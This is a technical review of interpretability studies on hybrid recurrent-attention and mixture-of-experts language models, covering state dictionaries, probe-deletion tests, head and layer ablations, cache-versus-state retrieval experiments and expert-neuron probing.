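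Young also changed the form of the text by amplifying features in Qwen3.5-4B that respond to the ends of sentences. Line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens over 40 prompts, but rose back to 13.4 when he amplified the features more strongly. Amplifying a random feature at that higher strength gave 19.0, so the choice of feature seems to matter, though Young picked the best strength after seeing the results. The same method failed to change how often the model wrote proper nouns, because no feature in the head he used distinguished them well from other words.

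Paulo and colleagues had already added vectors to the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024 and shifted the models' behaviour, so Young's claim that WriteSAE is, to Young's knowledge, the first cache-level steering in a state space or hybrid recurrent layer is too broad. Young cites their study, but groups it with work on residual streams and "hidden-state offsets". WriteSAE is new in a narrower sense, because it edits the state with pieces shaped like a single token's write and uses a formula to choose the direction.

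### Where WriteSAE fails

Only 316 of the 2,048 dictionary atoms in the main head were active on the validation texts, so the usable dictionary is much smaller than its nominal size. A different training method kept almost all atoms in use but raised the number active at once from 32 to about 1,142, which is too many for most people to make sense of.

The atoms also depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary. When Young retrained it with other seeds, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.9), though the proportions of the two broad kinds of atoms stayed roughly the same. An auditor who has labelled one atom as tracking proper names, for example, can't carry that label over to a retrained dictionary and has to start labelling again. It is also unclear which of the dictionaries, if any, describes the model's own units.

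Young measured how closely the better-aligned atoms resemble the model's writes at the positions where they fire. The median cosine was 0.262 in the 0.8B model, 0.152 in the 4B model and 0.085 in the 27B model. Even the lowest value is well above the score for random rank-one matrices, about 0.001, but it is far from a match. Young attributes differences in alignment between architectures, such as 0.180 for RWKV-7 and 0.0575 for Mamba-2, to how each writes to its state. But Qwen3.5 uses the same write rule at every size, and its alignment still falls by almost the same factor between 0.8B and 27B. Only a version of DeltaNet without a forget gate came close to a perfect match, at 0.997.

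In the one head of Qwen3.5-4B where Young repeated the replacement test, the atoms did better than deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. This dictionary rebuilt the state with about a quarter of the 0.8B model's error, so poor training does not explain the result. The training objective is a more likely cause. WriteSAE learns to rebuild everything accumulated in the state, and an atom can be active because of something an earlier token wrote. A dictionary may therefore rebuild the state accurately without containing the latest write. Young suggests training on the writes directly, but has not tested this.

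WriteSAE was also only partly successful on Mamba-2. The replacement test worked, but the formula for logit changes had an $R^2$ of −0.07, slightly worse than predicting the average every time, and edits based on the formula did not make the chosen words any more frequent in 3,600 trials. The formula also failed in the 4B head. On RWKV-7, even replacement was near chance, at 45.3%. So far WriteSAE offers a way to read and change parts of the state in one small model. It is not yet known whether it works in the Gated DeltaNet layers of a model like Qwen3.5-397B, and the 4B result is a reason for doubt.

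### Readable information that survives deletion

Simple probes take less compute than dictionaries, and most audits of a model's internals would probably start with them. Auditors usually then delete the direction the probe found and check whether the model still does the task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can give the wrong answer.

Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M on two artificial tasks. In Parity, the model receives zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In Dyck-2, it receives brackets and outputs the current nesting depth. The probes use the residual stream after each layer, so the experiment tests what the recurrent layers pass on, not the state inside them.

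In Mamba's last layer, probes decoded the bracket depth with 99.0% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points. On Parity, which probes also decoded with about 98% accuracy in the last layers, deletion had practically no effect. These results don't establish that the model ignores the information, because the full vector one layer earlier nearly determined the answer. When Jiang replaced the residual stream there, at the position of the answer, with the vector from a run on a different input, 97.5% of the difference in logits between the two runs carried over on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck-2, even though the last layer still received the original input's history from all other positions. Doing the same after the last layer gives 100% by construction, because only the output step follows.

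This happens because deleting one direction does not delete the information. Suppose a model stores the answer $y$ twice, as the vector $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry, and so can the model. Jiang trained new probes after each deletion, and they recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In a small four-layer Mamba trained on Parity, for example, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% with a new probe afterward.

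Jiang then deleted directions one at a time, training a new probe each time, until probes could no longer decode the answer or 256 of the 768 directions were gone. This changed the result completely. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy each model lost, averaged over four training runs.

| Task and model | Probe directions deleted | As many random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 89% | 1% |
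| Parity, Pythia-160M | 71% | 2% |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 71% | 10% |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 92% | 42% |

Both models needed the information that had seemed irrelevant. The results varied widely between training runs, and in most runs probes could still read some of it when the budget ran out, so complete deletion might reduce performance even more. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. In one run of the four-layer Mamba, no linear probe could read parity after 23 deletions, but the model solved the task.

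The gap also appears in transformers. Pythia showed it here, and *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports an extreme case in Llama-3.2-3B. Probes identified with 100% accuracy which task a prompt demonstrated, but replacing the activation at a single probed position never made the model switch tasks, in any of its 28 layers. Switching tasks required changing activations at several positions.

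If an auditor finds a direction for "this answer is false", deletes it and sees no change in behaviour, Jiang's results mean that the auditor can conclude almost nothing about whether the model uses the information. The auditor can check whether the information is still there with a new probe on the changed activations. A large drop in performance is not conclusive either, since the model may depend on that one direction for something while the information remains elsewhere. The auditor also has to probe and edit the same vector, which is easy to get wrong in Mamba. Its code returns a block's output and the residual stream separately, and the stored residual stream is one block behind. In the middle of the network, the stored stream differs from the correct vector by 31% of its length, and at either end by over 90%.

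### Different heads with the same effect

Probes can also mislead about where a computation happens. Many transformer heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found a related behaviour in the hidden attention matrices of Falcon-Mamba-7B, where the first token received the largest share, especially in the last layers.

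In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied the gate that controls how strongly each token writes to the state. In Mamba, this gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as the start-of-text marker and line breaks. They call this the state sink. Every channel has its own gate in Mamba-1, but all channels of a head share one in Mamba-2.

In the revised version of the Mamba-2 paper, Jiang no longer claims to have found the heads responsible for the computation, because another selection of heads turned out to matter as much. *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026), the original version, described a small group of heads that carry out the computation and a much larger group that only detects boundary tokens.

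The original selection contains the heads whose gates respond specifically to the start marker, about 5% of all heads in the 2.7B model. The alternative takes the same number of heads with the strongest gate activation at that marker. Only 13 of 254 heads are in both sets. The table shows how much removing each set raised the loss, in nats, compared with removing random heads. An increase of one nat reduces the probability of the correct token to about 37% of what it was.

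| Heads removed | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific response | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Strongest response | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specific, without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Strongest, without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

For line breaks in the 2.7B model, both sets of heads still have an effect without the heads they share. At the start of a text in the same model, nearly all of the second set's effect comes from the 13 shared heads. The results therefore show that a single probe can miss heads that matter, but they do not show two complete and independent circuits in every case.

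The signal that the probe reads also had little effect on the loss. When Jiang and Zhang removed the part of the gate that depends on the current token, the loss rose by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats when they removed the same heads' output. The first intervention left the gates at their learned default value, so the gates may still matter, but their response to boundary tokens explains little of these heads' importance.

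The heads do matter for other tasks. When the 2.7B model had to retrieve a detail from a text of 1,024 tokens, removing these heads reduced its success from 30 out of 30 trials to none. Removing the same number of other heads with similarly strong gates left it at 30. An auditor who switched these heads off to change how the model treats the start of a text would also have disabled its retrieval.

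In Mamba-1, the channels that the probe found did carry the effect, and four Pythia models did not show the complication either. Jiang and Zhang suspect that the shared gate is the cause, because one gate controls many channels with different functions, but this is a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways. If it is right, the problem should also appear in Qwen3.5, whose Gated DeltaNet heads each have a single forget gate and a single write gate, but Jiang and Zhang did not test hybrids. Their proposed check is to choose heads with a second kind of probe and then remove the heads that only one of the probes found, which needs only two more ablations.

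### How much of the state needs reading

An auditor might not have to inspect the whole state. Wan and colleagues examined a pure Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and 192 heads, each with a 256 by 256 state. Each state is a sum of up to 256 rank-one parts, whose sizes are its singular values. The team counted how many of the largest parts it takes to reach 95% of the state's energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. For example, if the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1. The largest part holds 91% of the energy and the first two hold 99%, so the count is two.

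In most heads the count was far below 256, and it varied greatly between heads. Young's measurements on Qwen3.5-0.8B are consistent with this: the largest singular value was about 12 times the second in layer 1 but only 3 times in layer 17. Reading the same number of directions from every head would therefore waste effort on some heads and miss much of what others hold.

Every write to the matrix lies along its token's key, so the directions that the keys use most are a natural place to look for stored information. The individual numbers in the matrix are also the wrong units to select. Wan and colleagues compared two ways to compress the state while running the model. Pruning keeps some of the original key dimensions and drops the rest. SPARE keeps the directions that the keys use most, and keeps more of them for heads with a more complex state.

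| State kept | Method | Loss on Wikipedia text | Retrieval, four choices | Average of three question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 2.290 | 70.5% | 41.0% |
| A quarter | Pruning | 2.653 | 33.2% | 29.0% |
| A quarter | SPARE | 2.534 | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| An eighth | Pruning | 3.068 | 23.4% | 16.8% |
| An eighth | SPARE | 2.817 | 56.8% | 26.4% |

With a quarter of the state, SPARE kept most of the model's retrieval ability, while pruning reduced retrieval accuracy to not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Giving every head the same number of directions lowered retrieval accuracy by 14 to 23 points, although it did slightly better on ordinary text at the smaller sizes.

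Even with SPARE, shrinking the state to a quarter of its size raised the loss by 0.244, which makes the correct next token about 22% less likely on average, so the small parts of the state are not just noise. That increase may overstate what an auditor would miss, because Wan and colleagues ran the model on the compressed state, where errors can build up from token to token. An auditor who only reads a compressed copy does not disturb the model. Nobody in these studies tested how well probes work on such a copy.

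Energy is a risky guide for an audit in any case. A write that has faded to 0.36 of its size keeps only 13% of its energy, so an instruction from early in a text could fall outside the 95% and still affect the answer when a later query matches its key. Other information may be gone. Hossain, Logan and colleagues, in *Characterizing Mamba’s Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, study which kinds of words and texts Mamba's state tends to lose. An auditor who can't find something in the state needs to know whether the state has lost it or whether it is in a small part that the method left out.

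## Which layers retrieve information in hybrid models

Several groups have disabled either the attention layers or the recurrent layers of a single trained hybrid model to find out which layers retrieve a fact from earlier in the text. These tests keep the training text, tokenizer, model size and prompts the same, unlike most comparisons between separate Mamba and transformer models.

The layers of a hybrid model train together and depend on each other's outputs, so if retrieval fails after a layer is removed, that does not prove the removed layer did the retrieving. Recurrent layers trained alongside attention may never learn to retrieve facts, even if they could have learned to without it. The number of layers removed can also differ between the two types. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

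### Removing attention heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) investigated why recurrent models lag at recalling details from their prompts. Much of their evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model has to both know the right answer and find its letter in the prompt.

In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, two kinds of attention heads retrieve information. A gather head in layer 16 collects the words of each answer option at the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the right option. Bick and colleagues cut the model off after layer 17 and kept only the gather head in layer 16 and the aggregate head in layer 17. This smaller model still scored 66% on MMLU, but removing either head lowered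 the score to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on six tests that need little retrieval stayed at 39%. In the full model, other heads partly compensate. When the task was retrieval from a dictionary of 20 entries, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama. However, the recurrent heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens, so these models need more heads. The cut-down Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of the MMLU score, Llamba needed two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

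Another test used a version of Llamba made by distilling each layer separately. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama. Replacing its layer 17 with Llama's raised the score to 50%, while replacing most other layers barely changed the score or lowered it. Poor aggregation in one layer therefore explains about half of the gap in this model.

In Zamba2-7B, the hybrid in the study, the attention layers seem to handle aggregation. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from passing information to the last token, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on the tests that need little retrieval stayed at about 70%. The recurrent layers remained intact but did not make up for the loss.

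*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) removed attention from three hybrid models: RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has 51 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The models had to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of essays. Without attention, all three scored zero, even when they were given the text and question twice, which can help recurrent models.

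In RecurrentGemma-2B, blocking attention to just the target sentence while the model answered lowered its score from 50.3% to 3.7%. Restricting attention to that sentence instead raised the score to 85.7%, so attention to the other tokens had been reducing it.

Michalak and Abreu also report that about 15% of the attention heads are enough for nearly perfect retrieval. This figure is uncertain because they describe Jamba's retrieval as collapsing at six heads per layer in one passage and as nearly perfect at five in another. Jamba lost about six points on MMLU with five heads and about 42 with no attention. Bick and colleagues' results suggest that the larger loss may occur because MMLU also requires retrieval.

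Michalak and Abreu show experimentally that these hybrids can't retrieve the sentence without attention. They also conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but they never removed those layers, so they haven't shown that attention can retrieve the sentence without them.

### Removing recurrent layers

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) removed either the attention layers or the recurrent layers from two hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates the two kinds of layer, while Falcon-H1-0.5B runs them side by side in every block. Removing either kind lowered MMLU accuracy from 49% in Qwen and 57% in Falcon to 21–25%.

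They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between.

| Model | Unchanged | Without attention | Without recurrent layers or paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that the recurrent part contributes most to predicting ordinary text. The evidence is better for Falcon than for Qwen, because in Falcon they switched off one path and left the rest of the block running. In Qwen, they removed 18 recurrent layers, including their feed-forward networks, but only six attention layers. Removing 18 random layers did even more damage than removing the recurrent ones, raising average perplexity to about 1.7 million.

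The random tests also show how much a single layer can matter. Each of the five trials removed six random layers. The one that included the first layer had a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Compared with those four, removing attention was more harmful than removing random layers. Attention seems unusually dispensable only when the first-layer trial is included, which raises the average to 41,154.

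These results show that the hybrids need both parts, but a model without most of its layers fails at almost everything. To find out what each part contributes to retrieval, researchers need to leave the layers running and change only the information that reaches them.

### What the cache and the state carry forward

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read a context, then kept only the key–value cache or only the recurrent state. Each model then read a question and answered it with all its layers running. In one task, the context was a dictionary and the model had to give one of its values. In the other tasks shown below, the context was an instruction to answer only in a certain language, or a description of a character such as a pirate. The table gives success rates in percent for six of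 the nine models tested.

| Model | Dictionary, cache only | Dictionary, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only | Character, cache only | Character, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 14 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 0 | 8 | 83 | 31 | 66 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 | 0 | 1 | 79 | 6 | 28 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 18 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 14 | 80 |
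| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99 | 0 | 1 | 72 | 8 | 94 |

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that attention retrieves particular items, while the recurrent state controls how the model responds. The dictionary results fit this conclusion in all nine models, but the results for language and character are less uniform. Playing the character worked slightly better from the cache than from the state in Falcon-H1-7B, and clearly better in Falcon-H1-34B.

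Emptying the cache or the state creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, every answer gave the dictionary value from the cache's context in the language of the state's context, as did 71–72% of answers in Falcon-H1-34B. The cache also contained a language instruction, but when it conflicted with the one in the state, the models usually followed the state's.

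A model can report an instruction without following it. With only its attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B named the requested language in English in 90% of trials and in the language itself in only 5%. With only its recurrent state, the figures were 10% and 95%. Falcon-H1-3B showed no such reversal on the same probe.

The state also keeps a rough impression of the content. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B using only the state wrongly identified a related but missing word, such as "sleep", as part of the list in 87% of trials. It did so for only 10% of unrelated words. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, the error rate for related words was 29% with either store, so the two stores do not reliably differ in this respect.

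*Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on longer texts, averaging 84,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly in normal use. It answered 20.2% correctly when information from the text could reach the question only through attention, and 5.1% when it could do so only through the recurrent state. The model may be able to answer some of that 5.1% without the text.

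With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text, but 46% when it did not. It kept 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. The recurrent state therefore matters more when the model has to combine or rephrase information, though attention is still important in those cases.

The architecture makes a certain division of labour between attention and the state likely, but training can change it. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 34.6% in normal use and 25.0% with attention alone, but stayed at 5.0% with the state alone. Lee and colleagues then added training passes in which attention could not reach the earlier text. This raised accuracy in normal use over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.9 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points in Nemotron-H-4B. It also substantially improved performance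 with the state alone.

In both studies, "attention only" means that the recurrent layers carry no information from the context to the question. They still process the question itself, so they can help determine what attention retrieves.

### Building the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied this step in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, IBM's family of Mamba-2 hybrids. Each prompt contained eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, attention layer 19 is the first to retrieve the value. Zeng and colleagues call it the reader, and they call the three recurrent layers just before it (16 to 18) the address block.

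Removing the address block's recurrent outputs left accuracy at 100% on the main prompt format. But the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's margin in favor of the right answer fell by about half. Later attention layers retrieved the value instead, so measuring accuracy alone would make the block seem irrelevant.

Transplanting the address block's output gave a very different result. Zeng and colleagues took the output at the last token of a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another key in the same dictionary. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Transplanting the output of any other recurrent block, or of any single layer in the address block, had no effect.

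They also tested whether the address block affects the reader's query at the last token or the keys at the dictionary entries, and found that it mainly affects the query. They measured how strongly the reader favoured the right entry by taking the logarithm of the attention that entry received and subtracting the logarithm of the average for the other entries. The difference was 5.45 normally, 1.36 when the query was computed without the block, and 4.80 when the keys were computed without it.

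The target comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying that state from one prompt to another just before the last token redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at the last token redirected none. But the answers in these prompts start by repeating the key, as in "The value of mango is", so the state only has to carry "mango" across a few tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the state would keep a target over a long text.

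The computation even transfers between architectures. Without its address block, Granite-4.0-H-1B had an accuracy of 1%. Accuracy rose to 92% with the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in its place and linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. A linear map without the recurrent computation reached only 24%. The transfer from Granite's 7B model to Qwen3.5-9B worked much less well. Accuracy measured at the first reader was 46%, compared with 75% for the original and 35% with the block removed.

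The circuit also changes with size. The table gives results after removing or transplanting all the address blocks of a model together.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
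| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer.

### When the question does not name the key

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested questions that require two lookups. For example, a story contains "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", and the model has to say where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to find her name before it can look up her location.

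To see what the model carries forward, they copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, Alice is in the office, according to line 14. In the second, she is in the garden, and line 14 puts Bob in the kitchen. If the copied vector contains a finished answer, it should favour "office". If it contains a position in the text, it should favour "kitchen", and if it contains Alice's name, "garden". A fourth place, the hall, serves as a baseline:

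$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the change in a place's logit, and a positive $\kappa$ means the vector makes the model look up Alice in the new story.

In Nemotron-H, this effect grew until layer 40, the last of four attention layers. Just after that layer, copying the vector shifted the output towards "office" instead, because the model had already looked up the answer in the first story. Attention layers produced 95% of the shift towards the finished answer. Injecting the changes in only eight heads of layer 40 reproduced nearly all of the effect of copying the vector.

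Kale and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers before the reader with outputs from a run about Bob. In all four hybrids tested, this moved part of the lookup from Alice to Bob. In Nemotron-H, doing the same to comparison layers promoted Bob's location almost as much, but only replacing the selected layers' outputs greatly weakened the lookup for Alice. The evidence that the selected layers are needed to find Alice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they alone carry the name.

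Retrieval can continue after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced the state of the recurrent layers after it with the state from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, the answer moved towards Alice's new location. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7. This is usually too little to change the answer, since odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "garden" would still be about 7 to 1. When they also skipped the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the new location was the top answer rose by 22 percentage points.

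This contradicts the claim that recurrent layers in hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval. It is compatible with the zero accuracy on the dictionary task, because probabilities can shift slightly without raising accuracy above zero. The effect also depends on the task, since it appeared in Nemotron-H for places but not for numbers.

### One lookup from start to finish

Suppose a hybrid reads "mango=wood" early in a prompt and later has to give the value of "mango". The experiments suggest the following sequence:

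1. The first recurrent layers process "mango" and "wood". Removing them destroys retrieval, but it also ruins the model's predictions in general. Zeng and colleagues could replace the first block with a linear map applied to each token separately and keep 100% accuracy, so retrieval doesn't need this block to move information between tokens.
2. The model links the two words. No study has shown where this happens in these hybrids. A map that treats each token separately can't create the link, so later layers must be able to do it.
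3. Attention layers store keys and values for the entry in their cache. Combining caches and states from different contexts shows causally that the value comes from the cache.
4. When the question arrives, recurrent layers before the reader store "mango" as the target. Transplanting their state shows this causally in Qwen3.5-9B.
5. At the last token, these layers write a vector from which the reader forms its query. Transplanting that output changes the answer, and recomputing the attention scores shows that it acts mainly through the query.
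6. The reader finds the entry and copies its value. In Qwen3.5-9B, its attention moves to the new entry after a transplant. The tests on individual heads in Nemotron-H and other hybrids provide causal evidence that attention heads perform the lookup.
7. Later layers turn the result into an answer. They may also retrieve the value again, as the later attention layers did when Zeng and colleagues removed the address block.

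Nobody has tested the whole sequence in one model, and the detailed tests used short artificial prompts.

### Where to look in a hybrid

In several of the hybrid models tested, a few attention heads seem to do most of the retrieval, so someone tracing the source of an answer can start with the attention layers. Blocking those heads from attending to a passage is also a promising way to stop the model from quoting it.

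Attention maps show which tokens a hybrid model attends to, but not why. If the model answers from the wrong clause of a contract, the mistake could have arisen earlier, when recurrent layers built the query. To test this, an inspector could run the model on a clearer version of the question, copy the recurrent state from before the attention layer into the original run, and check whether attention moves to the right clause.

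Tests of which layers retrieve information should replace activations as well as remove them, and should cover groups of layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the address block or transplanting only one of its layers would have falsely suggested that the block doesn't influence the answer. In larger models, an inspector may have to change several blocks at once.

If a model can quote a rule from its prompt, the rule is in the cache, but the model may still not follow it, so instruction-following needs a separate test. The experiments on language suggest that changing the recurrent state can change whether the model follows an instruction. They did not test safety rules, such as an instruction to refuse certain requests.

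Software can also make a recurrent state look as if it carries no information. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations ignore a restored state, without any error message, when the model reads several tokens at once. In one model, restoring the state at first did not change the logits at all. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the largest logit change was 12.1.

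## Whether experts do jobs that can be named

The record of which experts processed each token would be far more useful to an inspector if each expert had a job that a person could name, such as closing brackets or continuing legal citations. Herbst and colleagues argue that they do. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones and concluded that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, and that one sentence can describe most experts. Three other studies from 2026 reach less hopeful conclusions, partly because they examine the router's choices instead of the neurons.

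### A toy model of superposition in experts

One reason to expect cleaner neurons in experts comes from Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, and each number stood for one feature, which was often absent (zero). The network had to compress the list and then rebuild it. The dense version computes

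$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$$

where $W$ has 20 rows, one per hidden dimension, and 100 columns, one per feature. In the MoE version, each expert has its own smaller matrix $W^e$, and a router picks $k$ experts for each input.

The length of a column is about 1 if the network fully represents that feature and 0 if it ignores it. The sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension. A dense network that represents 40 features in 20 dimensions has 2 features per dimension. If there is more than 1 feature per dimension, features have to overlap, which is called superposition.

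Chaudhari and colleagues compared the dense network with three MoE networks of the same total size, which had 4 experts with five dimensions each, 10 with two, and 20 with one. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the experts became more numerous. They attribute this to features in an expert competing only with others in the same expert, while any feature in a dense layer can interfere with any other. The share of active experts in the MoE networks stayed between 20% and 25%, so the comparison shows an effect of more and smaller experts, not of sparser routing.

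The trend may also depend on how they averaged over experts. Their measure is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $\|W^e\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared column lengths and $m$ the number of dimensions per expert. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router picks the expert and as the expert's average share of the router's weight. These are the same on average only if the router picks one expert. With five experts per input, the probabilities add up to 5 but the weight shares to 1. If the calculation used weight shares, it understated superposition by a factor of two in the 10-expert network, which used two experts per input, and by a factor of five in the 20-expert network. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts is safe, because there $k = 1$.

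In these experiments, the dense network had more superposition, but it also reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, which does not guarantee that each neuron responds to only one feature. For example, if a network stores two features along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer, the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

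Even by this definition, 461 of the 1,000 toy experts, ten from each of 100 networks, represented no feature without superposition. Another 387 represented one such feature, and 152 represented more than one. The router's choices still tended to match what the experts represented. When the only active feature was one that a single-feature expert represented without superposition, the router picked that expert 67% of the time, compared with about 10% overall.

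### What single neurons can detect

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained language models. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 elements of program code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without.

Herbst and colleagues then trained k-sparse probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models. A k-sparse probe uses only the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups. If a neuron averages 2.1 on tokens in code comments and 0.1 on other code, the difference is 2.0, and a probe with $k = 1$ uses only that neuron unless another differs more. They trained the probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest, with $k$ ranging from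 1 to 64.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall $R$ (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the dense models, single neurons did poorly and the scores rose with $k$. In the MoE models, the best single neuron often did almost as well as 64 neurons, and this held for all four kinds of concept. The MoE models' advantage was larger with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored higher than comparable dense models but lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

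If a probe can detect a concept from one neuron, that suggests the concept is concentrated in that neuron, but does not show that the neuron responds only to that concept, which "monosemantic" also requires. The LaTeX examples came from research papers and the code examples from GitHub. A neuron that fires on both subscripts and the names of spices would pass the test for subscripts, because research papers with LaTeX rarely mention spices.

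### Sparser models get more chances

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported only the best layer of a dense model or the best expert of an MoE model. They wanted to compare both designs at their best, but a model with more experts has more candidates to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent it, so sparser routing leaves fewer test tokens per expert. The table shows the number of candidates and the number of test tokens per expert, calculated from the sizes the paper lists and assuming that the router spreads tokens evenly.

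| Model | Share of experts active | Layers or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 |

Scores from small samples are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 32 probes would typically score about 82% on 1,250 tokens, and the best of 6,144 would score about 95% on 78 tokens. These figures don't estimate the actual bias, because real experts differ in quality and receive uneven shares of the tokens. But the bias would produce the same trend with sparsity that the study reports, and the description of the method includes no separate set of tokens for choosing the best probe.

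The router can also raise the scores by changing the mix of tokens. Half of the original tokens have the concept, but the share might be 90% among the tokens sent to an expert that receives mostly subscripts. A probe that always predicts the concept is present would then have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they do not describe rebalancing the tokens afterwards. Some of the high scores could therefore be due to how the router selects tokens rather than to a neuron that cleanly detects the concept.

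They tested the probes on new tokens, so memorised training examples cannot explain the gap. They also searched every layer, so the gap does not come from looking in the wrong layer of the dense models. Finally, they compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that is similar in total size but uses seven times as many parameters for each token. OLMoE still scored higher with one neuron, so a larger number of parameters is unlikely to explain the gap.

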